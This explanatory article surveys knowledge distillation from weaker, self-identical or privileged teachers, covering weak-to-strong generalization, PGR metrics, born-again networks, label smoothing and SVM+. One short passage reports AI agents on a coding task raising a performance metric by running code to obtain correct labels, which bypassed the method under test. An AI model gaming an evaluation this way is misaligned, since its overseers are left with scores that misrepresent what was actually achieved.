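# When a Less Capable Teacher Model Improves or Degrades a Stronger Student

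## What makes a teacher weaker, and what counts as improvement?

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Engineers mostly use it for compression, where a large, accurate teacher trains a small student that costs less to run. Researchers have also tried teachers that are smaller, less trained or less accurate than their students. The student often still improves, but sometimes it gets worse. These results are confusing partly because "weaker" can refer to several different shortfalls and "improves" doesn't specify which score the student has to beat.

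### The training signal

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, named the method and gave it the form that most later work uses. A classifier assigns a probability to every possible answer, and they argued that even the small probabilities carry information. For example, a classifier is unlikely to mistake a photo of a BMW for a garbage truck, but far more likely to do that than to mistake it for a carrot. The teacher's full set of probabilities, called its soft labels, therefore shows which wrong answers are more plausible than others, information that an ordinary training label such as "BMW" leaves out.

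If true labels exist as well, the student can train on both. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, a study of language models, write the loss (the quantity that training pushes down) in the usual way:

loss = (1 − α) × CE(y, p) + α × KL(q ‖ p)

The student's probabilities are p and the teacher's are q. The true label y puts probability 1 on the right answer and 0 on the rest. The cross-entropy, CE(y, p), is minus the logarithm of the probability the student assigns to the right answer. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(q ‖ p), is the sum of q × log(q/p) over all answers; it is zero when the student matches the teacher and grows as their probabilities diverge. The mixing coefficient α sets the teacher's share of the loss, from 0 (true labels only) to 1 (teacher only). Many implementations also flatten both sets of probabilities with a "temperature" above 1, so that the small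 ones count for more, but Lu and Liu leave it at 1.

For example, a student might be classifying a photo of a dog as dog, wolf or truck. The true label y is (1, 0, 0), the teacher's soft label q is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and the student currently outputs (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). With α = 0.5, the loss is 0.5 × 0.693 + 0.5 × 0.072, or about 0.38. This total gives little indication of how training will change the student's scores. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization* (Yuan, Tay and colleagues, 2019) provides a more useful form of the loss. At temperature 1, and up to a constant, it equals ordinary cross-entropy against a blended label, (1 − α)y + αq, which here is (0.8, 0.15, 0.05). Subtracting the student's output from this blend gives the push on each answer's score, which is +0.3 for dog, −0.1 for wolf and −0.2 for truck. The true label alone would have pushed wolf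 and truck down by 0.25 each, so the teacher adds the information that wolf is a more forgivable mistake than truck.

Now suppose the teacher misclassifies the photo, predicting (0.3, 0.6, 0.1). At α = 0.5 the blend is (0.65, 0.30, 0.05), and dog still has the highest probability. Wolf becomes more probable than dog only when α exceeds about 0.77.

In many experiments with weak teachers, the student trains on the teacher's outputs instead of true labels, which amounts to α = 1. Researchers call these outputs weak labels, and they can be soft or just the teacher's top answer. In both cases, nothing in the loss corrects the teacher's mistakes, such as taking the dog for a wolf.

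### Smaller, less trained, less accurate

Yuan and colleagues tested two kinds of weak teacher, a smaller network and an undertrained one, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes. In both cases the student also learned from the true labels. In "reversed" distillation, the compact MobileNetV2, with 68.38% accuracy, taught the larger ResNet18, which reached 77.28%, compared with 75.87% without a teacher. In "defective" distillation, ResNet18 was the teacher, and it was weak only because its training stopped after one pass through the data, at 15.48% accuracy. It still raised MobileNetV2 from 68.38% to 70.65%.

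Teacher strength is harder to define for language models, because size and training data partly substitute for each other. Lu and Liu trained 24 teachers, in four sizes from 0.7 to 8 billion parameters, on between 10 and 300 billion tokens (word fragments). They scored each one by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The smallest model trained on the most data reached 12.5, and the largest trained on the least data reached 12.8. Their main student, with 1.7 billion parameters and 50 billion training tokens, reached 12.2 without any teacher. That largest teacher is nearly five times the student's size, but it was trained on a fifth of the data and predicts text slightly worse, so it is stronger by size and weaker by the other two measures.

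A smaller model can also be better than a larger one. In the same study, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens slightly outperformed a 3.8-billion-parameter model trained on 50 billion, with lower perplexity (10.2 against 10.3) and higher average benchmark accuracy (43.2% against 42.2%). As a teacher for the larger model, it would count as "weak" only by size.

This case is easy to miss in fine-tuning, where a pretrained model gets further training on one task. In the first large experiment with weak labels, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*) fine-tuned a small model on true labels and then used its predictions to fine-tune a large one. The small model had therefore seen true answers for the task that the large one had not. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*) followed that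 recipe on 15 language tasks, with teachers of 1 to 3 billion parameters and students of 7 to 9 billion. Before any weak-label training, the students averaged 75.1% and the teachers 79.2%. The students ended at 82.5%, above their teachers, but more than half of their improvement only brought them level with the teachers.

*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) presents a theoretical model in which the teacher learns an easy, specialised skill through fine-tuning, while the student already has a harder, general one from pretraining. A teacher may also be better informed because it sees something in training that the student will not have when it is used, such as a worked solution.

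*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026), by contrast, includes a teacher that is both smaller and less accurate than the student. The teacher is a 1-billion-parameter model without task training that scores 43.1% on a set of multiple-choice benchmarks, while one of its students is a 13-billion-parameter model that starts at 73.8%. Both papers use the term weak-to-strong generalization, although the teachers in *Trust Functions* start below the student in accuracy and those in the other paper start above it.

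### Four things a student can beat

A claim that the student improved may rest on any of these comparisons:

- with the teacher, the model that labelled the student's data;
- with the student as it was before this training;
- with the same student trained without a teacher, on whatever true labels were available;
- with the clean-label ceiling, the score that the same student reaches when it trains on true labels throughout.

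A student that meets one standard for improvement may not meet another. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) prove a version of this for linear models with squared error and several teachers. They consider whether the student beats its own supervision, beats the best single teacher, or matches a student trained on clean labels, and show that none of these implies the others.

The third comparison is with a student trained directly on the true labels that were used to train the teacher. It is the easiest comparison to leave out, and it may matter most in practice. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li et al., 2025) defines an "outperforming ratio" for it, which is the error of the student trained directly on the few true labels divided by the error of the student trained on the teacher's labels. A ratio below 1 means direct training worked better. In one of the paper's simulations,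 the student's features had 100 dimensions, 90 of which the teacher shared. The student trained on the teacher's labels beat the teacher but did worse than the student trained directly. When the teacher shared only 10 dimensions, the student could beat both, given enough weak labels, until there were enough true labels for direct training to do better again.

The right comparison also depends on the setting. When a network trains from scratch, its score before training is no better than chance, so beating that score doesn't show that the teacher helped. Lu and Liu instead compare each student with a run at α = 0, which has no teacher but uses the same data, order and random seed. Because that run trains on true data throughout, it is both the no-teacher baseline and the clean-label ceiling, and any student that beats it has exceeded the ceiling. In the fine-tuning setup of Burns and colleagues,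 the student gets no true labels, so reaching the ceiling would be complete success.

Performance with true labels is only loosely a "ceiling", because a student can sometimes exceed it. Li and Cai give the example of a learner that always halves its target, an extreme form of the shrinkage that many training methods apply. If the truth is 1, true labels lead it to predict 0.5. A teacher that wrongly supplies 2 leads it to predict 1, because the teacher's error cancels the learner's own. Goel and colleagues also find room for improvement over their clean-label students, which averaged 86.3%. The teachers were right on some questions that those students got wrong, and a student that combined the correct answers of both groups would have reached 89.2%.

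### Performance gap recovered

Burns and colleagues condensed two of the four comparisons into one number, the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (trained student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the trained student 75%, and a student trained on true labels (the ceiling) 80%, the student has gained 15 of a possible 20 points, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.75. A PGR of 1 means that training on the teacher's labels worked as well as training on true ones. The research group EleutherAI notes that a student that imitates its teacher perfectly, including its errors, has a PGR of 0.

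The PGR formula doesn't include the student's initial accuracy. Suppose the student in the example scored 78% before training. Training then lowered its score by three points, yet PGR is still 0.75. Putting 78% into the formula in place of the trained student's score would give 0.90. This is a realistic worry for large models, because Burns and colleagues found that their largest models, given five worked examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning, came close to fine-tuned accuracy on many tasks.

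Other measures put the zero elsewhere. Hinton and colleagues reported that a distilled speech model kept more than 80% of the gain from an ensemble of ten models. Their zero was the same model trained without a teacher, and the teacher sat at the top of the scale, where PGR has it at the bottom. Uzunoğlu and colleagues place the zero at the untouched student:

recovery = (trained student − untouched student) / (ceiling − untouched student)

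If u is the PGR that the untouched student would get, recovery equals (PGR − u)/(1 − u). In the 78% example that is (0.75 − 0.90)/0.10, or −1.5, and the negative sign correctly shows that training made the student worse. The table applies both measures to three students that Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained on randomly chosen weak labels. The recovery figures are theirs, and the PGR figures are calculated from their accuracies.

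| Student | Teacher | Untouched student | Trained student | Ceiling | PGR | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 43.1% | 65.1% | 69.3% | 73.8% | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| OLMo2-13B | 43.1% | 73.8% | 74.7% | 81.2% | 0.83 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-14B | 52.6% | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.0% | 0.97 | 0.87 |

The two OLMo2 students had similar PGR scores, but on the recovery measure one gained nearly half of the available benefit and the other about an eighth. The 13-billion-parameter model would have had a PGR of 0.81 before any training.

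PGR can also be lower than recovery. In the averages of Goel and colleagues, where the teacher started ahead of the student, PGR comes to 0.46 and recovery to 0.66. Neither measure is always stricter, so the safest practice is to report all the underlying scores.

PGR is also unreliable when the teacher's score is close to the ceiling, because dividing by a small gap magnifies noise. If the teacher scores 79% and the ceiling is 80%, a random half-point change in the student's score moves PGR by 0.5. EleutherAI dropped four of its 25 datasets because the teacher, the student and the ceiling model all scored almost perfectly on them.

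A high PGR also describes only one pair of models on one dataset. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had a team of AI agents try to raise PGR on a chat preference dataset. The agents reached 0.97, while two of the researchers had reached 0.23 after a week of tuning earlier methods. But applying one of the agents' best ideas to a production model gained half a point, which is within noise. On a coding task, some agents got the right labels by running the code. This bypassed both the teacher and the student, so the resulting PGR is not evidence of what a weak teacher can pass on.

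### Useful bias or inherited error

Burns and colleagues describe two possible outcomes when a strong model trains on a weaker model's labels. The student could learn to imitate the teacher, including its errors, because the loss rewards exactly that. Or the labels might only indicate which task is wanted, drawing out an ability the student already has. More generally, any teacher's signal biases the student towards some solutions and away from others. The question is when this bias leads to good solutions and when it passes on the teacher's errors.

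A teacher's accuracy does not by itself determine how accurate its student will be. Li and Cai construct two cases in which the teachers have the same average squared error, 5, and the same mix of large and small errors. In the first case, the large error lies in a direction that the student cannot represent, so the student does not learn it and has an error of 3. In the second, the student can represent the large error, so it learns it and has an error of 6.

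## Why can a network improve by learning from a copy of itself?

In self-distillation, the teacher has the same architecture as the student and trains on the same examples. It has no extra capacity and, unlike a model that teaches itself with extra context, no extra information. If the student ends up better than the teacher, the benefit must come from how the teacher's outputs change the training targets or from training a second time. Because self-distillation rules out most other explanations, it is a good setting for studying the useful kind of bias.

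### Born-again networks

Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018) ran the best-known experiments in *Born-Again Neural Networks*. They trained a network on true labels until it converged. They then trained a second network of the same design, starting from new random weights, on the first network's soft labels. They called the second network a born-again network and used it to teach a third, continuing for up to three generations of students. Finally, they averaged the predictions of several generations to form an ensemble.

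Their headline result on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in 10 classes, was an error of 3.5% from a 16-million-parameter DenseNet (a type of image classifier) whose teacher had an error of 3.81%. The full results are less impressive, because only five of the eight students beat their teachers, and the largest network had already reached 3.37% when trained on true labels alone.

The results on CIFAR-100 are clearer. Furlanello and colleagues trained two first-generation students for each of four DenseNets, and all eight beat their teachers by 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points. Later generations helped less reliably. One network's error went from 17.16% to 16.26%, then 16.30%, then 15.5%, the best result for a single network. Another network's error rose between its second and third generations. The best ensemble, which averaged the largest teacher with its two successors, had an error of 14.9%.

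These students did best with no true labels in the loss (α = 1). Omitting the labels carried little risk of teaching wrong answers, because the teachers generally classified all of their training images correctly. The teachers' outputs also added the probabilities of the other classes, which the labels don't include.

Hinton and colleagues had attributed the value of soft labels to the similarities between classes that those small probabilities reveal. Furlanello and colleagues noticed that the whole benefit might instead come from giving some examples more weight than others. Suppose the student gives the correct class, "dog", a probability of 0.5. A true label pushes the score for dog up by 0.5, while a teacher that gives dog 0.6 pushes it up by only 0.1. Soft labels therefore weaken the training signal from examples on which the teacher has low confidence.

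The paper uses two control objectives to separate the explanations. The first trains on true labels only, but multiplies each example's loss by the teacher's highest probability. This keeps the reweighting and discards the teacher's probabilities for the wrong answers. The second keeps the teacher's highest probability and randomly shuffles the rest among the other classes. A soft label of 0.6 for dog, 0.3 for wolf and 0.1 for truck might become 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, which is just as soft but wrongly implies that the dog looks more like a truck than a wolf. The table gives the CIFAR-100 errors.

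| DenseNet size (parameters) | Teacher | Student, full soft labels | Student, confidence weighting | Student, shuffled probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3 million | 18.25% | 16.95% | 17.84% | 17.84% |
| 16.1 million | 17.69% | 16.69% | 17.42% | 17.43% |
| 22.4 million | 17.16% | 16.36% | 17.16% | 16.84% |
| 50.4 million | 16.87% | 16.00% | 17.12% | 16.34% |

Confidence weighting helped two networks, left one unchanged and hurt one, so reweighting probably explains little of the benefit. The shuffled labels helped all four networks, by an average of 0.4 points, compared with 1.0 for the full soft labels. So some of the benefit remains when the information about similar classes is wrong, but more than half seems to depend on that information. These proportions are rough, because the two first-generation students of the smallest network differed by 0.66 points when only their random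 seeds were different.

### Soft labels as label smoothing

Soft labels can help even if their small probabilities are in the wrong places, because they relieve a pressure that true labels create. A true label sets a target probability of exactly 1, which a network can approach but never reach, so training keeps pushing the scores further apart. Label smoothing, a standard technique, prevents this by spreading a small part of the target equally across all classes. Yuan and colleagues point out that this is the blended label of distillation, (1 − α)y + αq, with a "teacher" q that assigns every class the same probability. On this view, distillation is label smoothing with a learned q instead of a uniform one.

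This would explain why the teachers in their experiments could be so poor. The table shows how one student, MobileNetV2, did on CIFAR-100 with different teachers.

| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 68.38% |
| Uniform probabilities (label smoothing) | 1% | 69.32% |
| ResNet18 after one pass through the data | 15.48% | 70.65% |
| ResNet18, fully trained | 75.87% | 71.05% |
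| ResNeXt29 after a quarter of its training | 51.94% | 71.52% |
| ResNeXt29, fully trained | 81.03% | 71.65% |
| A trained copy of the student | 68.38% | 70.96% |
| Hand-made probabilities | 100% | 70.88% |

Training ResNet18 fully instead of for a single pass raised its own accuracy by 60 points but its student's by only 0.4. In the reversed experiments, MobileNetV2 also improved its students. It raised ResNet50's accuracy by 1.14 points, to 79.30%, and ResNeXt29's by 0.50 points, although ResNeXt29 was nearly 13 points more accurate than MobileNetV2. The gains were sometimes very small. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, a teacher with 9.41% accuracy improved MobileNetV2 by 1.16 points but ShuffleNetV2, another small network, by only 0.15.

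The most striking case is the hand-made teacher, for which Yuan and colleagues assigned 99% to the correct class, divided the rest equally among the others and applied a high temperature. These labels contain no information about which classes look alike, yet they worked nearly as well as a trained ResNet18. They conclude that softening matters at least as much as class similarity. This is hard to reconcile with the result for shuffled born-again labels, which lost more than half of the benefit. But shuffling supplies false similarities, while a hand-made teacher supplies none, so the shuffling test may understate the benefit of softening alone. Yuan and colleagues also chose a separate temperature and α for each network, and some of the hand-made teacher's lead over plain label smoothing may come from that tuning.

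A trained teacher can also soften the labels for some examples more than others, which isn't possible with uniform or hand-made labels. Zhang and Sabuncu (2020) argue in *Self-Distillation as Instance-Specific Label Smoothing* that this is the teacher's main advantage. For example, an ambiguous photo of a dog should get a softer label than a typical one.

They tested this by holding the average amount of smoothing fixed. In one condition, every training label gave the correct class a probability of 0.85. In the other, the labels came partly from a teacher of the same design, with a temperature chosen so that the correct class also received about 0.85 on average, but more on some examples and less on others. Self-distillation did better in every comparison, on three image datasets and two types of network, with five runs of each. The teacher's labels also contained class similarities, so this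 result alone doesn't show that the variation in smoothing between examples was responsible. Their Beta smoothing method tests the effect of this variation more specifically. It has no separate teacher and treats all wrong classes equally, but it smooths an example's label more when a running average of the network's own predictions has low confidence. It beat uniform smoothing in all but one of the comparisons.

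*When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) reported that training a teacher with label smoothing could make the teacher more accurate but its student worse. In one experiment the teacher's error was 0.59% and the student's was 0.91%. This would suggest that soft labels are useful for more than their smoothness. One possible explanation is that smoothing removes the differences among wrong answers that a student can use. But the finding is disputed, so it is only weak evidence here. *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility* (Chandrasegaran, Tran and colleagues, 2022) describes later work that reached the opposite conclusion.

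### Regularization that builds up with each round

Label smoothing is a form of regularization, which is anything that discourages a model from fitting chance patterns in its training data. Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, proved that self-distillation can regularize a model even when the labels are numbers rather than classes, so there are no wrong classes to assign probability to.

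The idea is easiest to see in kernel ridge regression, which fits a curve to data while penalizing complicated curves. Borup and Andersen (2021), in *Even Your Teacher Needs Guidance*, analyse it with a fixed penalty λ. Mathematically, the training labels split into independent patterns, and each pattern has a strength d that depends on the inputs and on the kind of curve the method favours. Broad, smooth trends usually have a high d and rapid wiggles a low one. The fitted curve reproduces a fraction d/(d + λ) of each pattern. A student that trains on the fitted values instead of the labels multiplies what is left by the same fraction again, so that after t rounds, counting the first fit to true labels as round one, the share that remains is

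(d/(d + λ))^t

With a penalty of 1, the shares are as follows.

| Pattern strength d | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.9% | 82.6% | 75.1% | 38.6% |
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 9.1% | 0.8% | 0.08% | under 0.01% |

After three rounds, the strong pattern keeps three quarters of its size and the faint one less than a thousandth. Whether this helps depends on where the noise is. Suppose the labels contain a true signal of size 3 in the pattern with strength 10, and only noise, of size 2, in the pattern with strength 1. After the first fit, the signal has shrunk by 0.27 and the curve still contains noise of size 1.0, for a total squared error of 1.07. A second round brings the loss of signal to 0.52 but halves the noise, and the error falls to 0.52. By the third round, little noise is left to remove, so the further loss of signal raises the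 error to 0.62. By the fifth, the error is 1.30, higher than with no self-distillation. With endless rounds, the curve would become flat and the error would reach 9.

A larger penalty in a single fit would also suppress noise, but self-distillation does better in this example. No single penalty gets the error below about 0.68, because a penalty large enough to remove the noise also removes a lot of the signal. Repeated multiplication separates strong patterns from weak ones more sharply. This helps only if the signal is in the strong patterns. If the signal were in the weaker pattern and the noise in the stronger one, each extra round would remove signal faster than noise.

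Mobahi and colleagues fix the permitted training error instead of the penalty. Since the targets shrink, the same permitted error allows a looser fit each round, until a curve that is zero everywhere satisfies it. The model then collapses to zero and stays there. They prove that at least (r − 1)/κ rounds of self-distillation are possible before this happens, where r is the typical size of the original labels divided by the typical permitted error, and κ is the strength of the strongest pattern divided by that of the weakest. In their example with 11 noisy points from a sine wave, the curve improved at first, then became too flat, and collapsed after four fits.

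They also self-distilled image classifiers for many rounds on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. As the theory predicts, accuracy on the original training labels fell, while test accuracy rose and then fell. But the turning point varies between setups. When Zhang and Sabuncu ran ten generations on CIFAR-100, test accuracy generally kept rising.

A proof about ridge regression doesn't automatically apply to neural networks, which train by gradient descent and often have no explicit penalty of this kind. In *On student-teacher deviations in distillation*, Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023) analyzed gradient descent. In linear regression, gradient descent learns strong patterns first. By time t, it has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−dt) of a pattern with strength d. If the teacher stops training at time T, its student has learned (1 − e^(−dt)) × (1 − e^(−dT)) of the pattern by time t, again a product of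 two fractions. The paper proves that when student and teacher have learned a strong pattern equally well, the student has learned less of any weaker one. It also reports the same tendency in small neural networks trained with cross-entropy.

### True labels as a brake

The analysis so far assumes that each student trains only on its teacher's outputs. Borup and Andersen add true labels in every round and show that this prevents the collapse. If the teacher's outputs have a fixed share α below 1 in the training target, repeated rounds converge to the same curve as a single fit with penalty λ/(1 − α). With λ = 1 and equal shares, the penalty is 2, and the strong pattern settles at 83% and the faint one at 4.8%. In the noise example, the error settles at 0.69. Without true labels, the error is lower (0.52) if training stops at exactly the right round, but much higher (9) if it never stops.

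True labels therefore limit both the harm and the benefit, which may explain why their effects differed in the born-again experiments. Adding them to the loss made the first-generation student worse for all four DenseNets on CIFAR-100. For the smallest network, the error was 17.68% with true labels and 16.95% without. But in tests with two small language models, the students succeeded only with true labels in the loss. With them, the larger model's test perplexity fell from 71.87 to 68.56. Furlanello and colleagues suggest that the effects differed because the language-model teachers, unlike the image classifiers, were far from fitting their training data perfectly.

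A student gains less from a worse teacher, and a bad enough teacher harms it. Furlanello and colleagues also trained a DenseNet with teachers of a weaker design, Wide-ResNet. Trained on true labels, the DenseNet had an error of 17.69%. A teacher with an error of 19.08% reduced that to 16.79%, nearly as good as the result from an identical teacher, while a teacher at 20.88% hardly helped, reducing it to 17.52%. With teachers at 25.32% and 30.05%, the student's error rose to 18.49% and 24.93%, worse than with true labels but still better than the teachers' own.

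By contrast, Yuan and colleagues got a clear improvement from a teacher that was wrong 85% of the time. Their students always learned from true labels as well, which the main born-again experiments on images left out. The experiments also differ in other ways, including temperature and architecture, so the comparison isn't controlled. But it is consistent with the arithmetic of blending true labels with the teacher's predictions, which favours the right answer unless the teacher's share is large.

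### Students that fail to match their teachers

A student with the same architecture as its teacher could in principle reproduce the teacher's outputs exactly, but it would then have the same accuracy. To improve on the teacher, its outputs must differ. Nagarajan and colleagues start from a finding by Stanton and colleagues (2021) that such students often differ substantially from their teachers, and that students that match more closely can generalize worse. This finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that distillation works by transferring the teacher's knowledge as faithfully as possible.

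Nagarajan and colleagues compared the two models' confidence on individual examples, in more than 20 combinations of model and dataset, to see what form the mismatch takes. In most cases the student exaggerated the teacher's confidence levels. On image tasks, it was typically even less confident than the teacher where the teacher's confidence was already low, while on most language tasks it was even more confident where the teacher's confidence was high. There were exceptions, particularly on language tasks when the student and teacher had different architectures.

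They argue that this exaggeration comes from the stronger preference for dominant patterns. Unusual examples depend more on weak patterns, which the student learns less well, so it becomes less confident on them. The same preference suppresses noise, which is why the student can differ from its teacher in this way and still have better test accuracy. This link is proved only for simple models, and the evidence for larger networks is experimental. Still, unlike an explanation based on copying, it accounts for both the student's improvement and its failure to match the teacher.

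### Is it worth training several generations?

*Revisiting Self-Distillation* (Pham, Cho and colleagues, 2022) tested whether self-distillation still helps when the teacher is already well trained. In one earlier experiment by Mobahi and colleagues, self-distillation raised a ResNet50's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 80.5% to 81.3%. A smaller ResNet18 trained by Pham and colleagues reached 95.57% on true labels alone, which suggests that the ResNet50 teacher was not well trained.

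The gains persisted but were small on CIFAR-10. The first student beat its teacher in 11 of 12 settings, but never by more than 0.3 points, and more rounds added little. With equal weight on the teacher and the true labels, ResNet18 rose from 95.57% to 95.84% in the first round, then fell to 95.60% and 95.59% in the next two. On CIFAR-100, the first-round gain was larger, from 78.22% to 80.71% with heavy data augmentation. Pham and colleagues kept the version of each network with the highest test accuracy, which probably makes all these scores slightly too high.

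They also averaged the predictions of several ResNet18s trained independently from scratch. This ordinary ensemble beat the born-again ensemble at every size and for all three values of α they tried, though the gap narrowed as the teacher's share of the loss fell. They attribute the gap to each generation matching its teacher's outputs more closely than the previous generation matched its own teacher's. An ensemble benefits when its members make different mistakes, and self-distillation makes them more alike. The 14.9% error of the best born-again ensemble is therefore good evidence for averaging networks, but poor evidence for training each one on the previous one's outputs.

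The same results count against another explanation of self-distillation, the "multi-view" hypothesis of Allen-Zhu and Li. They propose that a network learns only some of the features that identify a class, such as a car's wheels but not its headlights. Its student learns those features from the soft labels and finds others through its own random initialization, so it works like a small ensemble. If this fully explained self-distillation, each generation should add features and accuracy should keep rising. In most of the settings Pham and colleagues tested, accuracy levelled off or fluctuated after one round.

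They propose instead that self-distillation leads to flatter minima, where the loss changes little when the network's weights change slightly. In their measurements, students usually had flatter minima than their teachers. But flatter minima weren't consistently more accurate. On SVHN, a set of photos of house numbers, the first student was more accurate than its teacher (95.94% against 95.23%), although its minimum was less flat. On CIFAR-10, a training method designed to seek flat minima found less flat ones than self-distillation did, yet without data augmentation it was more accurate, at 96.25%. Flatness may therefore be a frequent side effect of self-distillation rather than the reason it works.

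A single network may be able to get the benefit of repeated generations with less training. Zhang and Sabuncu found that over ten generations the teachers' labels became softer and varied more from example to example. They then trained just one generation of students from one teacher and raised the teacher's temperature instead. The best of these students clearly beat the best network from the ten-generation chain. Anyone with enough compute to train several networks will probably do better to train them independently and average their predictions, though this requires running all of them for every prediction. If only one network can run, a single round with a well-chosen temperature seems to provide most of the benefit of self-distillation.

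## What can a teacher pass on when it sees more than its student?

A teacher that is no larger or better trained than its student can still have an advantage if it sees something the student doesn't. Gavrilov (2012), in *SVM+*, gives the example of predicting a treatment's outcome after a year from a patient's current symptoms. Old records also show how each patient's symptoms developed over the first three months. A model can use that development in training, but not for a new patient, for whom only current symptoms are known. Vashist and Vapnik (2009), in *A new learning paradigm*, called such data privileged information.

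### Knowing which examples are hard

Their method, SVM+, extends the support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary between two classes and tries to leave a margin on either side. In most real data, some examples fall inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary. An example's slack is how far it falls past the edge of its own class's margin. An ordinary support vector machine has to work out the boundary and every example's slack from the same inputs, so an unusual example can easily pull the boundary out of place. Given the slack values, it would only have to find the boundary.

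Nobody can realistically supply these numbers by hand, so SVM+ estimates them from the privileged information with a second function, called the correcting function. In the medical example, a sudden relapse in the second month might mark a patient whose outcome the first symptoms could not have predicted. Training can then allow a large error on that patient instead of distorting the boundary to fit that case. Sharmanska, Quadrianto and Lampert (2014), in *Learning to Transfer Privileged Information*, interpret the approach the same way. They used attributes, image tags and boxes drawn around objects to learn which images were easy and which were hard, and found that this could improve a classifier that receives only the image.

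In theory, the benefit is faster learning. Learning theory puts an upper bound on how much worse a classifier does on new data than on its training data. With n training examples, this bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n if some available boundary separates the classes perfectly, but only 1/√n if none does. Ignoring constants, reducing the bound to 0.001 takes a thousand examples at the faster rate and a million at the slower one. Knowing the slack values would in effect make an inseparable problem separable, so the student could learn at the faster rate.

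*On the Theory of Learning with Privileged Information* (Pechyony and Vapnik, 2010) states the conditions for the faster rate in terms of the available correcting functions. Roughly, a simple function of the privileged information has to predict the slack values well. If identifying the patients whose outcomes are hard to predict takes as flexible a function as predicting the outcomes themselves, the learner has only replaced one difficult problem with another.

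A good explanation can be more useful than more detailed data. *Privileged Information for Data Clustering* (2013) describes an experiment in which Vapnik used poetic descriptions of images of numbers as privileged information. The descriptions were more useful for learning than higher-resolution versions of the images.

### Generalized distillation

SVM+ works only for support vector machines. *Learning Using Privileged Information* (Vapnik and Izmailov, 2015) added a second mechanism, in which the student learns to estimate the teacher's privileged information from the ordinary inputs. This can be harder than the original task. If the input is a biopsy image and the privileged information is an oncologist's report on it, predicting the report is probably harder than predicting whether the tissue is cancerous.

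Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues (2015), in *Unifying Distillation and Privileged Information*, avoid that step by passing on only the teacher's conclusions. Their method, generalized distillation, works with any kind of model and has three steps:

1. Train the teacher to predict the true labels from the privileged information.
2. Compute the teacher's soft labels for the training examples, at a chosen temperature.
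3. Train the student to predict from the ordinary inputs, using a mixture of the true labels and the teacher's soft labels.

Ordinary distillation is the special case where both models see the same inputs and the teacher is more flexible. When the teacher has privileged information, it can be the simpler model. A classifier that reads oncologists' reports might need to learn only what a few dozen terms imply, so a small number of reports may be enough to train it. The student has to find the same distinction in millions of pixels. The teacher's soft labels indicate which biopsies are clear cases and which are borderline, so the student doesn't have to infer this from noisy labels.

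Lopez-Paz and colleagues use learning rates to explain when a teacher that sees more than its student should help. A student that learns directly from true labels has an error of about C/√n, where C measures its flexibility and n is the number of examples. If it learns from a teacher with flexibility c, its error is about (C + c)/n^r, where r lies between 1/2 and 1. For example, with C = 10, c = 1, r = 0.75 and 10,000 examples, the error is 0.1 without the teacher and 0.011 with it. Both ways of learning also have an error that more data can't remove. In this example, the benefit disappears if the teacher's predictions are systematically wrong by more than about 0.09. Lopez-Paz and colleagues also assume that r is above 1/2 without proving it, reasoning that soft labels carry more information per example than true labels.

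Four simulations tested different kinds of privileged information. Each used 200 training examples with 50 features and a linear classifier, and the student trained only on the teacher's outputs (α = 1). The table gives accuracy on new examples.

| What the teacher sees | Teacher | Student without teacher | Student with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each example's exact distance from the true boundary, when the labels are noisy | 96% | 88% | 95% |
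| The features without the noise that the student sees | 90% | 68% | 70% |
| The three features that matter, the same three for every example | 98% | 89% | 97% |
| The three features that matter, a different three for each example | 96% | 55% | 56% |

The first kind of information nearly closed the gap between student and teacher. In the second simulation, the teacher was 22 points better than the student, but the student gained only two points, which wasn't statistically significant. The fourth simulation had a similar result, and *Gaussian Process Classification with Privileged Information by Soft-to-Hard Labeling Transfer* (2018), using other methods, also found that privileged features that differed from example to example rarely helped.

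On real images, generalized distillation improved a student that saw handwritten digits at 7 × 7 pixels when its teacher saw them at 28 × 28. Both learned from 300 or 500 examples, and the benefit was smaller with 500. In another test, the teacher saw clean photos and the student saw noisy ones. The teacher's soft labels did not help the student when they covered only the 300 photos that already had true labels. The student improved only when the teacher also labelled the rest of the 50,000 training photos, so in that case much of the benefit came from more labelled data.

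### Does the extra information cause the gain?

Born-again networks improve without any privileged information, so when a student of a privileged teacher outperforms one trained normally, the gain may come from distillation itself. The proper control is a student whose teacher has no extra information. In *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information*, Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues (2024) re-examined earlier work and concluded that the improvements may not have come directly from privileged information. In their experiments, state-of-the-art methods failed to transfer privileged information effectively across a wide range of applications.

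The mathematics of SVM+ also gives reason for doubt. *Learning Using Privileged Information: SVM+ and Weighted SVM* (Lapin, Hein and Schiele, 2013) showed that SVM+ is a form of importance weighting, in which some training examples count more than others. The privileged information affects the classifier only through those weights, and a learner might be able to find good weights without it.

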